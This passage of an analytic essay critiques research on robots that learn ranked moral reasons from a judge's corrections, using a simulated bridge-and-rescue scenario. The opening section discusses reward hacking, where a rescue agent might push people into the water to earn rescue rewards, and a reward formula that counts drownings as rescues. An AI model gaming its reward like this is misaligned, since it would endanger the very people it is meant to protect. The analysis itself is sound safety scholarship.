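The hand-written rewards also create a risk of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Dargasz considered rewarding the rescue network for each person it pulled out, but predicted that it would probably learn to push people in so that it could rescue them. The network would then be carrying out the duty to rescue in an appalling way, even though its rules were sound. Dargasz did not test this prediction.

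Dargasz instead chose a reward that the agent earns only when the last person is out of the water, so pushing somebody in during a rescue merely delays it. When nobody is in the water, the quickest way to earn the reward may still be to push someone in and pull them out. This flaw did no harm in the tests because, under the default rules, the rescue network takes control only once somebody is already in trouble.

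The printed formula would also count a drowning as a rescue, because it gives a reward whenever the water goes from occupied to empty, and the simulation removes people from the map when they drown. The program evidently doesn't work this way, since the robot that went to the wrong spot would then have scored far more than 99. Still, the flaw shows how easily a formula can misstate a simple duty.

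Dargasz discusses two ways to avoid writing rewards by hand. One is to learn the reward from people's feedback on the robot's behaviour. The judge would then shape the robot's skills as well as its rules, which would bring the robot closer to what the judge has in mind. The other is to derive the reward from a logical formula that specifies what must always or eventually happen. This might let the robot find a better rescue than the judge would have thought of, which the judge might then mistake for disobedience.

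### Later software and missing tests

All these results come from one master's thesis, written within the group that proposed the method, and every test used a variation of the same toy world. The simulator also supplied the robot with the morally relevant facts, so the robot never had to work out whether a person in the water was drowning or swimming.

Jahn and colleagues mention two later implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for large language models. For these they cite software that Dargasz released in January 2026, rbama and guardiance, and no papers with results. They call the implementations proofs of concept and say that they are building a full version, which they will then evaluate.

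They plan to measure how much the moral reasoning reduces performance and increases computing time, and how reliably the agent behaves in new situations. The thesis offers a little evidence on both. In the main test the robot delivered every package, though Dargasz didn't report how much longer the deliveries took. The tests with moved dangers show that the robot's skills can fail quickly when its surroundings change.

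Jahn and colleagues also plan studies with real human overseers, but there is no evidence yet on how the method works with them. A person would probably miss some of the robot's moves and would react to being ignored differently than a program does. If the robot kept walking up to people on the bridge, a human judge might give a different reason for objecting each time. The robot could treat each reason as a new rule and rank it above the others, even though the judge only wanted it to keep its distance.

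## What makes one priority better justified than another

Dargasz argues that a robot with a competent judge acts justifiably, even when it knocks a pedestrian into the water on its way to a swimmer. An action is morally justifiable if *normative reasons*, which are facts that count in favour of it, support it sufficiently. The judge teaches the robot a comprehensive set of these reasons and a plausible ranking of them, and the robot's design ensures that it acts on what it has learned.

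The word "sufficiently" matters because the robot has a reason for either action at the bridge. The drowning swimmer is a reason to go, and the pedestrian is a reason to wait. Dargasz omits the word when restating the argument after the experiments, but without it the argument would justify almost any action. The reasons have to favour the action on balance, so the robot needs the right ranking as well as the right rules.

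The claim about the robot's design is too strong. After Dargasz moved the person who blocked one of the bridges, the robot still accepted the rule against pushing people off but did it anyway. A robot's makers have to test in each new setting whether it acts on its reasons.

Most of the argument depends on what the judge teaches. Dargasz calls this *sound normative reasoning*, but concedes that nobody can say conclusively what it is without knowing the truth about ethics, and the method is meant to work without that knowledge. Dargasz therefore requires only that the robot's decisions be competent, trustworthy and justifiable, not that they be correct in an absolute sense. But Dargasz has already explained justifiability in terms of sound reasoning, so the account is circular.

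One option is to call a ranking good enough if a thoughtful person could defend it. A robot that puts rescue first and a robot that puts not pushing first might then both act justifiably, which seems sensible in a hard case. But this standard weakens the judge's correction. If waiting was just as defensible, a judge who tells the robot that it *should* have rescued the swimmer is only expressing a preference.

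### The reasons a robot has and the reasons there are

Baum and colleagues call justification *internal* when it rests on the reasons the agent has, and *external* when it rests on the reasons that actually hold. Suppose that rescue really should come first at the bridge.

| What happens | Do the robot's own rules support it? | Do the actual reasons support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that has learned to put rescue first goes to the swimmer | Yes | Yes |
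| A robot that has learned the reverse waits | Yes | No |
| A robot that has learned the reverse misjudges a move and ends up saving the swimmer | No | Yes |
| A robot with no ranking draws the push rule and waits | Yes | No |

If the rule against pushing should really come first, every answer in the last column changes, but the middle column stays the same. The robot would behave as before, and its records would look just as good. Except by luck, its actions are externally justified only if the judge was right.

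Baum and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns good reasons will act in ways that are not just justifiable but justified. By their own definitions, the two terms seem to be in the wrong order. They use "justifiable" for external justification, which requires good reasons, whereas a robot could be internally justified by following its own rules, however bad they were. The conclusion makes more sense if "the reasons an agent has" includes only genuine ones. The robot that learned from a malicious teacher to wait *because* someone was drowning would then have a rule but no reason, and even its internal justification would depend on its teacher. Jahn and colleagues state that the quality of the agent's reason theory depends on the quality of the feedback, and leave the details of that relationship for later work.

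Dargasz sees reasons as having the advantage that people can use them without first agreeing on an ethical theory. This argument works well for the rules but is much weaker for the ranking. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, apply work on the general structure of norms to reinforcement learning, and their distinction between giving a reason and explaining why it is a reason helps here. The fact that people are dying is enough to answer why you should donate to Doctors Without Borders, but explaining why that fact is a reason to donate requires something more substantial. A utilitarian would point to the bad consequences of not helping, and a Kantian to a failure to respect people's dignity.

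The judge's correction gives only the simpler kind of answer. A utilitarian judge and a Kantian judge could both say "because the person was drowning", and both could also teach the robot the push rule. They may still disagree about which rule comes first, and the correction doesn't settle that, since it is equally true that someone was on the bridge. Dargasz suggests starting the robot with some reasons and an initial order that a wide range of theories support. This would supply both rules at the bridge but probably not their ranking.

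Even without a theory, a judge can rank two reasons by comparing the case with others where the answer seems clearer. Baum and colleagues offer no such comparison. They say they find it intuitively convincing that a robot that puts rescue first has good reasons for its decisions.

### Harming and failing to help

The philosopher Philippa Foot described a very similar case in her 1984 essay "Killing and Letting Die", and her intuition was the opposite. You are driving to save five people from the incoming tide, but someone is trapped on the narrow road ahead. If you stop, that person will be fine but the five will drown. Foot thought that you must stop, but that you could leave one person to drown elsewhere if that was the only way to reach the five in time. In her view, it takes more to justify starting a harmful sequence of events than to justify allowing one to continue.

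In her 1985 paper on the trolley problem, Judith Jarvis Thomson compared two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley. She held that a bystander may turn the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but may not push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Turning the trolley redirects a danger that already exists. The pedestrian in the robot's way was in no danger until the robot arrived, so Thomson's comparison also supports waiting.

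Dargasz shows how a designer could build this view into a robot by setting the limit on pushes at zero and the limit on drownings at one or some other small number. This differs slightly from ranking the push rule first, because a robot with a drowning limit of one may let one swimmer drown to avoid pushing a pedestrian, but not two. With two swimmers, the rules conflict again.

Elsewhere, Dargasz describes putting rescue first as giving up some safety to do what is morally optimal. Foot would not have accepted that description, because she thought stopping was right, not merely cautious.

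One defence of the robot's ranking is that the push is only a side effect. The robot has no use for the pedestrian's fall, and the rescue would go at least as well if the pedestrian jumped aside. By contrast, the man on the footbridge saves nobody unless the trolley hits him. This comparison works even for a machine that has no intentions. But Foot's driver has no use for the person on the road either. In an earlier paper, from 1967, she imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who could not be moved. She thought the hospital must not make the gas, even though that death would also be a side effect.

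The push would be easier to justify if it only risked making the pedestrian fall in. Few people object when ambulances endanger pedestrians on their way to emergencies, though nobody thinks an ambulance may run over someone standing in the road. On a real bridge, the pedestrian might step aside or grab a railing. In the simulations, however, anyone the robot bumps into on the bridge falls in, so the push is closer to running over the person in the road than to taking a small risk for the sake of the swimmer.

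The most convincing reply is that the robot can rescue the pedestrian too. The choice is then between frightening one person by pushing them into the water and letting another die, and many people who put the duty not to harm first would accept the push. Similarly, you may shove a stranger aside to reach a drowning child. In Dargasz's main test, the robot rescued everyone it pushed, but on the larger map it sometimes failed to get everyone out of the water, so a pedestrian there couldn't have relied on being rescued.

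But anyone who accepts this reply has given up the ranking the judge taught. They believe the robot may knock someone in *if it can probably get both people out*, whereas the ranking applies whether or not it can. The label $B$ contains no information about how the pedestrian would fare in the water.

The label $D$ also leaves out how the swimmer got there. If the robot knocked them in a minute ago and now leaves them to drown, it has killed them as well as failed to help. Ross counted repairing one's own wrongs as a separate duty from doing good. If the robot can save only one of two swimmers, that duty might be a reason to save the one it knocked in rather than one who slipped, but both have the same label.

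The difference between harming and failing to help may matter even more for a robot than for a passer-by, because somebody decided to put the robot there. A company that sends a machine across a public bridge has created the danger to the pedestrian, and usually had nothing to do with the swimmer's fall. If the water is deep and nobody knows how reliably the robot can pull people out, putting the push rule first seems better justified. With shallow water and a robot that has a good record of rescues, the reverse ranking is easier to defend. (What a judge should teach without knowing such things is a separate problem.)

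### Noticing what matters

To apply a ranking well, the robot has to notice which facts matter. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that nobody can write this skill down as a complete set of rules. In his example, a care robot reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine, and the patient refuses. A rule might tell the robot to alert the family if going without the medicine raises the risk of a lethal disease. But the right choice depends on factors such as whether the patient can still make rational decisions and whether his relatives are overbearing.

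A designer could add the condition that the family is appropriately concerned about the patient's health. Graff replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would then need more rules to recognise appropriate concern, which people show through what they say, their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else. If people instead tell the robot whether the family's concern is appropriate, they have done a crucial part of the moral reasoning themselves. This is true of the bridge robot, since the simulator gives it the labels $B$ and $D$.

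Graff also objects to correcting such systems by adding rules one at a time, because each new rule fixes one specific mistake without making the system better at noticing what matters in general. The bridge robot learns in this way. But the judge gives it a reason, whereas the machine-learning systems Graff criticises get only labels such as "this act is wrong".

The objection is more serious for some jobs than for others. Graff allows that such systems may be feasible in restricted areas where the skill of noticing matters less. A delivery route with a few known hazards might be one. Jahn and colleagues' example of a therapy chatbot looks much harder, because so much of what matters in therapy is particular to the patient.

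The robot must also distinguish a reason that is outweighed from one that no longer counts at all. In Ross's example, the accident outweighs your promise to your friend, but you may still owe them an explanation. If your friend had released you from the promise beforehand, that would have cancelled the reason to keep it, and you would have nothing to explain.

Now suppose the pedestrian is a lifeguard who sees the robot coming, shouts "go ahead" and doesn't mind getting wet. $B$ still holds because someone is on the bridge, but it is now only a weak reason to wait. A robot that ranks rescue first will make the right choice for the wrong reason, because it treats the pedestrian's claim as outweighed.

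This can affect what the robot does when there is a third rule. Suppose it also has a rule to hurry when carrying urgent medicine, and ranks this below the push rule. The rescue rule defeats the push rule, but the push rule still defeats the hurry rule. The robot may then take a slow route to the swimmer because of a lifeguard who had already waved it through, even though a quick route would have served both the swimmer and the patient.

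Horty's 2007 paper *Reasons as Defaults* extends default logic to cover cancelled reasons. It lets one rule exclude another, and an excluded rule no longer counts as triggered, so it cannot defeat other rules. Dargasz, like Baum and colleagues, uses a simpler version without exclusion. Adding exclusion would not be enough, because the judge would also need a way to teach the robot when one rule excludes another. The judge speaks only when the robot has failed to meet an obligation. A robot that waits needlessly for a willing lifeguard has met all of its obligations, so the judge never tells it that it could have gone.

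### When the same fact counts for less

Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that the force of any reason can change with its context, a view called *holism about reasons*. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but if you find out that they stole it from the library, having borrowed it from them is no longer a reason to return it to them.

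In the robot's reason theory, a given fact always supports the same kind of action and always has the same rank against another fact. Even a mild form of holism challenges this fixed ranking. Even if a person on the bridge is always a reason to wait, that reason may be strong over deep water and weak over a paddling pool. Knoks and Slavkovik report that, on the standard view in philosophy, the relative importance of two moral factors can reverse from one situation to another. They make this objection to a version of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method that puts all of an agent's values in a single order, but it applies equally to a fixed priority taught by a judge.

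Dargasz sees the ranking's independence from context as an advantage. It contributes to what Dargasz calls *moral robustness*, meaning that morally significant changes in behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A robot with a fixed ranking won't start pushing people because of a trivial change. But it also won't respond when the paddling pool becomes a deep river, so it satisfies only half of the definition.

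Jahn and colleagues hold that reasons are mostly stable. Harm, for example, counts against an action in both therapy and transport. A new environment may add exceptions without undermining what the agent has already learned. On this view, a designer can answer Dancy by giving the rules more specific conditions.

The bridge can show how this would work. The robot starts with the push rule $B \to \text{Wait}$ and the rescue rule $D \to \text{Rescue}$, and ranks rescue first. Let $H$ mean that the person on the bridge is above deep water, and $J$ that they are wearing a life jacket. After one incident, the judge says that the robot should have waited because the water under the pedestrian was deep. After another, the judge says that it should have gone because someone was drowning and the pedestrian had a life jacket. Each correction adds a rule and ranks it above the one the robot had followed:

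$$(B \to \text{Wait}) < (D \to \text{Rescue}) < (H \to \text{Wait}) < (D \wedge J \to \text{Rescue}).$$

When waiting and rescuing are incompatible, the robot now decides as follows:

| Facts | Rule that binds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| $B$, $D$ | $D \to \text{Rescue}$ | Goes to the swimmer |
| $B$, $D$, $H$ | $H \to \text{Wait}$ | Waits |
| $B$, $D$, $H$, $J$ | $D \wedge J \to \text{Rescue}$ | Goes to the swimmer |

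How much a pedestrian's presence matters depends on the other facts, even though the order of the rules never changes. Holism is a good argument against permanently ranking two coarse labels, but this robot takes account of context using only general rules.

The example depends on how many facts the judge can cite in a correction. Jahn and colleagues let a reason combine several facts, as in $D \wedge J$, but in Baum and colleagues' format the judge can cite only one label. If the judge cites the drowning, the robot ranks its old rescue rule above the rule about deep water, which contradicts the ranking it already has. If the judge cites the life jacket, the robot learns $J \to \text{Rescue}$, which is absurd because a pedestrian's life jacket only weakens the reason to wait and is not itself a reason to rescue anybody.

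The absurd rule could also be dangerous. It applies whenever someone in a life jacket crosses the bridge, even if nobody is in the water. In Dargasz's version, the rescue network would then take control, and in that situation its reward may encourage it to push someone in. The designers could avoid this by allowing combined reasons or by adding a label for each combination a judge might want to cite.

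Dancy could reply that the list of conditions will never be complete. The life jacket might be unfastened, or too small. Ten such yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, although the judge needs to address only those where the existing rules give the wrong answer. Finer conditions work well if exceptions are few and have labels, but badly in cases like Graff's care robot, where each new condition is as hard to apply as the original rule.

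Holism doesn't have to apply to every fact. Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, describe a weaker position on which some considerations count for an action in one context and against it in another, while others always count the same way. *Turning on Default Reasons* discusses a problem with the extreme view. If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, a person's danger seems to have no special status compared with the colour of their shoelaces. A designer who believed this would have no principled way to choose the labels. People who teach children to swim or drive manage with general warnings and a few exceptions, which suggests that some facts matter often enough to be worth putting into rules.

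### Acting for a reason

The title of Baum and colleagues' paper, *Acting for the Right Reasons*, implies more than doing the right thing. Knoks and Slavkovik explain the difference through *fittingness*, the idea that a response can get things right or wrong. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, but someone who does so because most doctors have brown eyes, or to look good, does not, even though the money helps just as much.

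They treat justification as a matter of fittingness. On that view, the robot that saved the swimmer through a misjudged move did not act justifiably, because it was not responding to the drowning. Baum and colleagues' external justification requires only that the reasons favour the action, so the robot's move counts as justified. This standard alone could not distinguish an agent that acts for the right reasons from a lucky one.

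A well-taught robot does better than the lucky one. If you take away the label $D$, it stops trying to rescue anyone, so the drowning explains why it attempted the rescue. A prohibition explains less of what the robot does. If the shield blocks the move down onto the bridge and the robot goes left, the pedestrian explains why it didn't go down, but it went left because that was the best move for its delivery.

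In his 2026 Utrecht University dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff denies that present or foreseeable AI systems have moral reasons. He bases this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a *form of life*, the background of shared reactions and practices that lets people understand one another. AI systems do not share ours, so in Graff's view the reasons that apply to us do not apply to them. They may still be *functionally moral* in limited areas, meaning they respond to the morally important features of a situation without having reasons of their own.

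If Graff is right, the robot has no reasons that could justify its actions internally, and it is unclear whose reasons could justify them externally, though the natural candidates are the people who deploy it. The company has a reason to make sure its machine helps drowning people, and the robot's reason theory is then a record of what the judge thought the company's machine should do. This doesn't change what happens to the swimmer, but the company couldn't defend a push by appealing to the robot's own reasons.

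Part of Graff's dissertation builds on the logic behind the robot, adding numerical weights to Horty's default rules to model moral reasoning. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, the moral rules in this framework are fixed, but the rule that weighs most can vary with the situation, and the system can learn the weighting from people.

In a separate paper, *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against explaining a black-box model's outputs by the model's own reasons. On one kind of account, a reason explanation cites states that cause a decision, but it is unclear how the internal states of such a model could amount to regarding something as worth doing. On another, the explanation has to show why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker, which requires the decision-maker to have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff worries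 that talk of a model's reasons gives users false expectations and may lead them to rely on the model too much.

Kevin Baum, first author of the 2024 paper on the robot, takes the other side. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons, starting from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. The abstract of a talk on this work, listed in the programme for Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), adds that such explanations can be faithful descriptions of what drives the outputs and not just convenient fictions. Jahn, Baum and colleagues are more cautious about moral agency and treat a system *as if* it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one.

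The bridge robot is an easier case for Baum's side than a black-box model, because engineers can read its rules and see which of them led to a rescue. But it is harder to argue that the robot sees anything good in rescuing people. If a judge told it that it should have stayed on the shore because someone was drowning, it would accept the correction, while a person would think that the judge had misspoken or was joking.

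## Judges who do not know what the outcome will be

Dargasz argues that putting rescue first is plausibly sound, but only on the assumption that the judge can't foresee what will happen. The judge can't estimate how long the swimmer will stay afloat, or how likely a collision is to knock the pedestrian off the bridge. A judge who knew the main map could hardly defend the ranking, because on that map the robot had time to let the pedestrian pass.

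### Leaving the outcome to chance

Dargasz also ran the trained robot, without retraining it, in a version of the simulation where outcomes depended on chance. A collision knocked the pedestrian into the water half the time, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning after each step. Each test ran 1,000 episodes, all starting from the same conflict, with a pedestrian in the robot's way and someone already in the water. In every episode, the robot rushed to the person already in the water and also delivered its package.

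| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

If the chance of drowning is $p$ per step and the swimmer has to survive $n$ steps, the chance of a successful rescue is $(1-p)^n$. The results at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.3$ both fit an $n$ of about 2.5, so the rescues were short. With the same $n$, raising $p$ from 0.10 to 0.11 should reduce successful rescues by about 20 in 1,000. The actual drop was 42, but chance could easily account for the excess.

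The robot may have saved fewer swimmers than the table suggests. It gets credit for emptying the water, even if the swimmer has already drowned and the robot pulls out the pedestrian it pushed in. It is also unclear which map the robot was on. Dargasz writes that only the odds changed, but the appendix lists the random versions with a larger grid and three bridges instead of one. On such a map, the robot might have been able to go around the pedestrian.

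Dargasz holds that the ranking is equally sound at 0.3 and 0.1, since the judge knows neither number, but accepts that people may resent the ranking more when most of the rescues fail.

### The price of waiting one step

Nobody tested a robot that waits, but the thesis's results allow a rough estimate that the thesis itself does not make. Suppose the pedestrian moves out of the way after one step. The swimmer then has to survive one more step, so waiting multiplies the rescue rate $S$ by $1-p$, which reduces rescues by $pS$ per episode.

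| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues if it rushes | Rescues if it waits a step | Rescues lost by waiting | Pushes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

For each additional swimmer it saves by rushing, the robot pushes about six people at the lower risk and between three and four at the higher risk. If a fall causes only a fright and wet clothes, six falls may be acceptable to save a life.

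But the pedestrian can drown as well. Suppose a pedestrian who falls in faces the risk once before the robot pulls them out. About 0.05 pedestrians per episode would then drown at a risk of 0.1, and 0.14 at a risk of 0.3. As on the main map, pulling them out also uses up the step that rushing gained, which reduces the number of rescues lost by waiting to about 0.04 and 0.08. On these figures, rushing kills about as many people as it saves at the lower risk, and more than it saves at the higher.

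All of this depends on how fast the pedestrian moves. If the bridge takes three steps to clear, waiting loses 0.21 and 0.27 rescues by the simpler calculation, and if the pedestrian never moves, every rescue is lost. The estimate also assumes that the risk is the same at every step, although a real swimmer tires.

The judge is supposed to know none of these numbers, so perhaps it is unfair to use them against the ranking. But ignorance doesn't obviously favour rescue either. A judge with no idea of the risk might treat every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a rescue of 2.5 steps, the average cost of waiting one step is then

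$$\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^{2.5}\,dp = \frac{1}{3.5 \times 4.5} \approx 0.06$$

rescues. If the judge is equally ignorant about collisions, the average chance of a push is a half, or about eight pushes for each additional swimmer saved. Treating all values as equally likely is a contestable way to represent ignorance, and a judge who doesn't know how long the bridge will stay blocked would get a higher cost. A cautious judge who looks only at the worst case gets no clear answer, since the worst result of rushing is that both people drown.

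The better argument for rescue is still that the pedestrian will probably just get wet. But to use that argument, a judge has to know something about outcomes, namely how reliably the robot pulls people out.

### Overfitting, or throwing away information

Dargasz regards the reward-trained agent's habit of waiting for the pedestrian as *overfitting*, or learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. A robot that waited like this at a real river might let people drown. The judge doesn't know that swimmers on the main map always last 15 steps, and so can't teach the robot to rely on it.

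The judge's ignorance of the outcome is an advantage, because simulations are full of made-up numbers and a moral priority shouldn't depend on them. For the same reason, Dargasz is wary of showing the judge the test results, since the judge could work out the odds from them and start ruling on the basis of one simulated river.

The random tests do little to support the argument, however. They show that the robot kept rushing when the odds changed, which was already certain because its ranking can't change with the odds. A comparison with the reward-trained agent would have been more interesting. Dargasz left it out because the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can't compute a reward weight for random environments. But the agent already trained on the main map could have run in them without a new weight. If it had waited one step as before, it might have lost a few more swimmers and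 pushed hardly anyone, which would be a mild kind of overfitting.

Dargasz also worries about sudden changes in behaviour. An agent that goes by expected results has to switch from waiting to rushing at some level of risk, and it might do so between 0.10 and 0.11, a difference nobody would call morally important. Any choice between two actions that depends on a quantity has such a switching point. The sudden change is less of a concern if the agent weighs the results sensibly, because the two actions are then about equally good at that point. A designer should worry instead about a switching point in the wrong place, which a reward function can easily produce without anyone noticing.

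The robot's behaviour also depends on such a number, the shield's risk threshold of 0.8. The network that estimates the risk of a push had trained on a map where every collision caused a fall, so it still rated collisions as near-certain pushes in the random tests. If Dargasz had retrained it with falls in half of collisions, its estimates would have settled near 0.5, below the threshold. The shield would then have let the robot walk into pedestrians even with nobody in the water, and the robot would have detected no conflict.

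Outside a simulation, the odds are part of the situation. Dargasz accepts this and suggests that frantic movements may mean a swimmer has little time left, while a calm swimmer can probably hold on. If the test odds came from real-world statistics, the judge should take them into account. Dargasz compares a strict ranking to the kind of deontological ethics that critics call fanatical because it keeps to a rule even when the result is a catastrophe.

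Still, more danger to the swimmer doesn't always make a stronger case for rushing. With a rescue of 2.5 steps, the benefit of saving one step is greatest when the risk is a little under 0.3 per step. At a risk of 0.6, the benefit is only about 0.06 expected rescues, less than at 0.1, because the swimmer will probably drown whatever the robot does. A judge who taught the robot to rush whenever the swimmer seemed to be in great danger would therefore be wrong in some of the most dangerous cases.

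The judge has good reason to ignore how long swimmers last in one simulation, but that reason doesn't extend to how long they last in real rivers. The usual cure for overfitting is more varied experience. Dargasz mentions training on maps with different drowning times as an alternative, and proposes it for a future comparison. A fixed ranking prevents overfitting to the simulation's odds, but it can still be a poor choice given the real odds.

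### Whose evidence counts

When the judge tells the robot that it *should* have gone to the swimmer, "should" can mean at least three things: what was best given all the facts, including those nobody knew at the time, what was best given the judge's evidence, or what was best given the robot's evidence. Philosophers often call the first the *objective* ought. The other two are *evidence-relative* oughts.

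On the main map these come apart:

| Standard | What it takes into account | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The swimmer has time to spare | Wait a step, then rescue |
| The judge's evidence | Someone is drowning and may have very little time | Rescue at once, according to Dargasz |
| The robot's evidence | The same view, plus thousands of practice rescues on this map | Probably wait a step |

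The last row is debatable, because the robot's rescue network never had to determine whether a rescue could wait. But the reward-trained agent got enough information from the same map to determine this. The robot therefore follows a ranking suited to someone who knows less than the robot could have learned.

The formal definitions don't settle which standard applies. They give the judge the complete state of the world as input, and Dargasz suggests that this state could include how long each person can stay afloat. On a literal reading, the judge would then know exactly what Dargasz assumes the judge doesn't know. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real adviser usually sees only part of the state, and may see different things from the agent, but they leave this out of their model for simplicity.

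The psychology paper *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) distinguishes between *actor information*, which only the decision-maker had, *judge information*, which only the judge has, and *joint information*, which both share.

Suppose the judge on the shore can see a lifeboat coming round the bend, and the robot can't. The robot pushes past the pedestrian, and the judge says it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The judge is right, given the facts, but the robot has no label for lifeboats, so it learns to put the push rule first even on days when no lifeboat is coming. Feedback that depends on information only the judge has teaches the robot poorly, because the robot won't have that information next time either.

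The robot may also have information that the judge lacks. Its camera may show the swimmer going under while the judge, who is further away, sees somebody floating calmly. If the judge says it should have waited, the robot can't object. Jahn and colleagues suggest that, in principle, the agent could challenge the rules it has been taught, although the adviser would keep the final say. Letting the robot send the judge its camera footage would probably help too.

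When a judgement is used to teach the robot, the most useful standard is which action was best given what the robot could perceive. But people investigating a swimmer's death may also want to know what would have saved the swimmer, even if nobody could have known it at the time, because they might find that the robot needs a better camera.

Jahn and colleagues let the agent use its own evidence when two duties are unranked. Until a judge ranks reporting a risk of self-harm against following the patient's wish not to intervene, the part of the therapy chatbot that chooses actions may decide between them by estimating how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would work. After the judge ranks them, it can no longer use those estimates to choose. That seems backwards if the judge knows less than the chatbot about the danger and the likely effect of intervening.

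### Ten miners and two shafts

Not knowing the outcome can make it hard to choose between two duties, and it can also make a third option better than either. The standard example comes from the philosopher Donald Regan, and *The miners paradox* quotes the version that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane published in 2010. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. Water is about to flood both, and you have enough sandbags to block only one.

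| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten die |
| Block shaft B | All ten die | All ten live |
| Block neither | One dies | One dies |

If the two shafts are equally likely, an average of five people die if you block either one, and one person dies if you block neither. Nearly everybody agrees that you should block neither. Blocking a shaft would lead to fewer deaths on average only if you were more than 90 per cent sure it was the right one.

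The advice to block neither shaft is strange because doing so is certainly not the best action given the facts. If the miners are in shaft A, you should block A, and if they are in B, you should block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that you should block one of them. One response is that this conclusion is about what you objectively ought to do, while the advice to block neither is about what you ought to do given your evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue, more radically, that this familiar form of inference isn't valid for conditionals about what one ought to do.

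In this case, an agent that works like the robot has one rule for protecting people in shaft A and another for protecting people in shaft B. Because the miners could be in either shaft, both rules apply. If a judge ranks the rules, the agent blocks the same shaft every time; otherwise, it picks one rule at random and blocks the shaft that rule protects. Leaving both shafts open fulfills neither duty, so the agent never does it, although it is the only sensible choice.

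The bridge can produce a similar case. Suppose the pedestrian has stopped on the bridge and won't move. If the robot rushes, it saves the swimmer about 76 per cent of the time at the lower drowning risk, but it pushes the pedestrian into the water half the time. If it waits, the swimmer drowns. The robot might be able to edge past slowly, which takes one step longer. It would then push the pedestrian into the water only 5 per cent of the time, but the chance of saving the swimmer would fall to about 68 per cent.

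Most people would want the robot to edge past the pedestrian. But edging past breaks both duties on their stricter readings, because the push rule keeps the robot off an occupied bridge and the rescue rule requires the fastest rescue, and neither ranking of the duties selects it. The parallel with the miners is imperfect, because edging past might be the best action even given the facts. Still, a robot that knew the pedestrian would keep their footing should rush, so here too the slower option is attractive largely because nobody knows whether the pedestrian would fall.

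A designer can handle the miners case by adding a label for ignorance. The agent then does the right thing if a rule such as "if you don't know which shaft the miners are in, block neither" ranks above the others. The judge can teach this rule through an ordinary correction, provided somebody has thought of the label. The rule works badly when the agent is 95 per cent sure which shaft the miners are in, because the agent still doesn't strictly know but should block that shaft. For cases like that, the agent needs rules that refer to probabilities.

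### Judging by results

A judge who can't foresee the outcome may still learn it before giving a correction. This is a drawback of the earlier suggestion that someone review the robot's footage the next morning, because by then the reviewer knows who drowned.

Baron and Hershey tested how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgments of a decision. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

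Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9 per cent. Many gave equal ratings because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey call the effect of success on the ratings *outcome bias*. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the result gave them no information about whether the decision was good.

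Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher, so telling a judge to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough.

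Telling the judge the odds may not be enough either. Accurate odds should correct *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was always likely. But the students in the heart case knew that the risk was 8 per cent and still marked the physician down, and Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat outcome and hindsight effects as independent in *Looking back on the London Olympics*.

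Outcome bias can badly mislead a robot that learns a ranking from one correction. Suppose the judge objects only when something goes badly. The robot waits, the swimmer drowns, and the judge says it should have rescued them. The robot now ranks rescue first, so it rushes at the next conflict. The judge says it should have waited if the pedestrian falls in, but says nothing if they keep their footing, although the robot did the same thing with the same odds in both cases. At the push rate in the random tests, the chance of five rushes in a row without a fall is about 5 per cent. This judge will therefore soon contradict the first correction, after which the robot follows neither duty when they conflict.

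The simplest protection is to stop the footage at the moment of decision. The judge in the 2024 design already rules on a state and a move, so a program that follows the definition includes no result that could bias the ruling. Jahn and colleagues allow the adviser to criticise longer courses of action, which include their effects on the environment, so their version needs more care.

Hiding every result would go too far, though. Baron and Hershey point out two ways outcomes can properly inform a judge. First, if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that there were warning signs. This matters less for a robot, because an engineer can look up what it perceived. Second, when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly, outcomes reveal the odds, just as you can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it.

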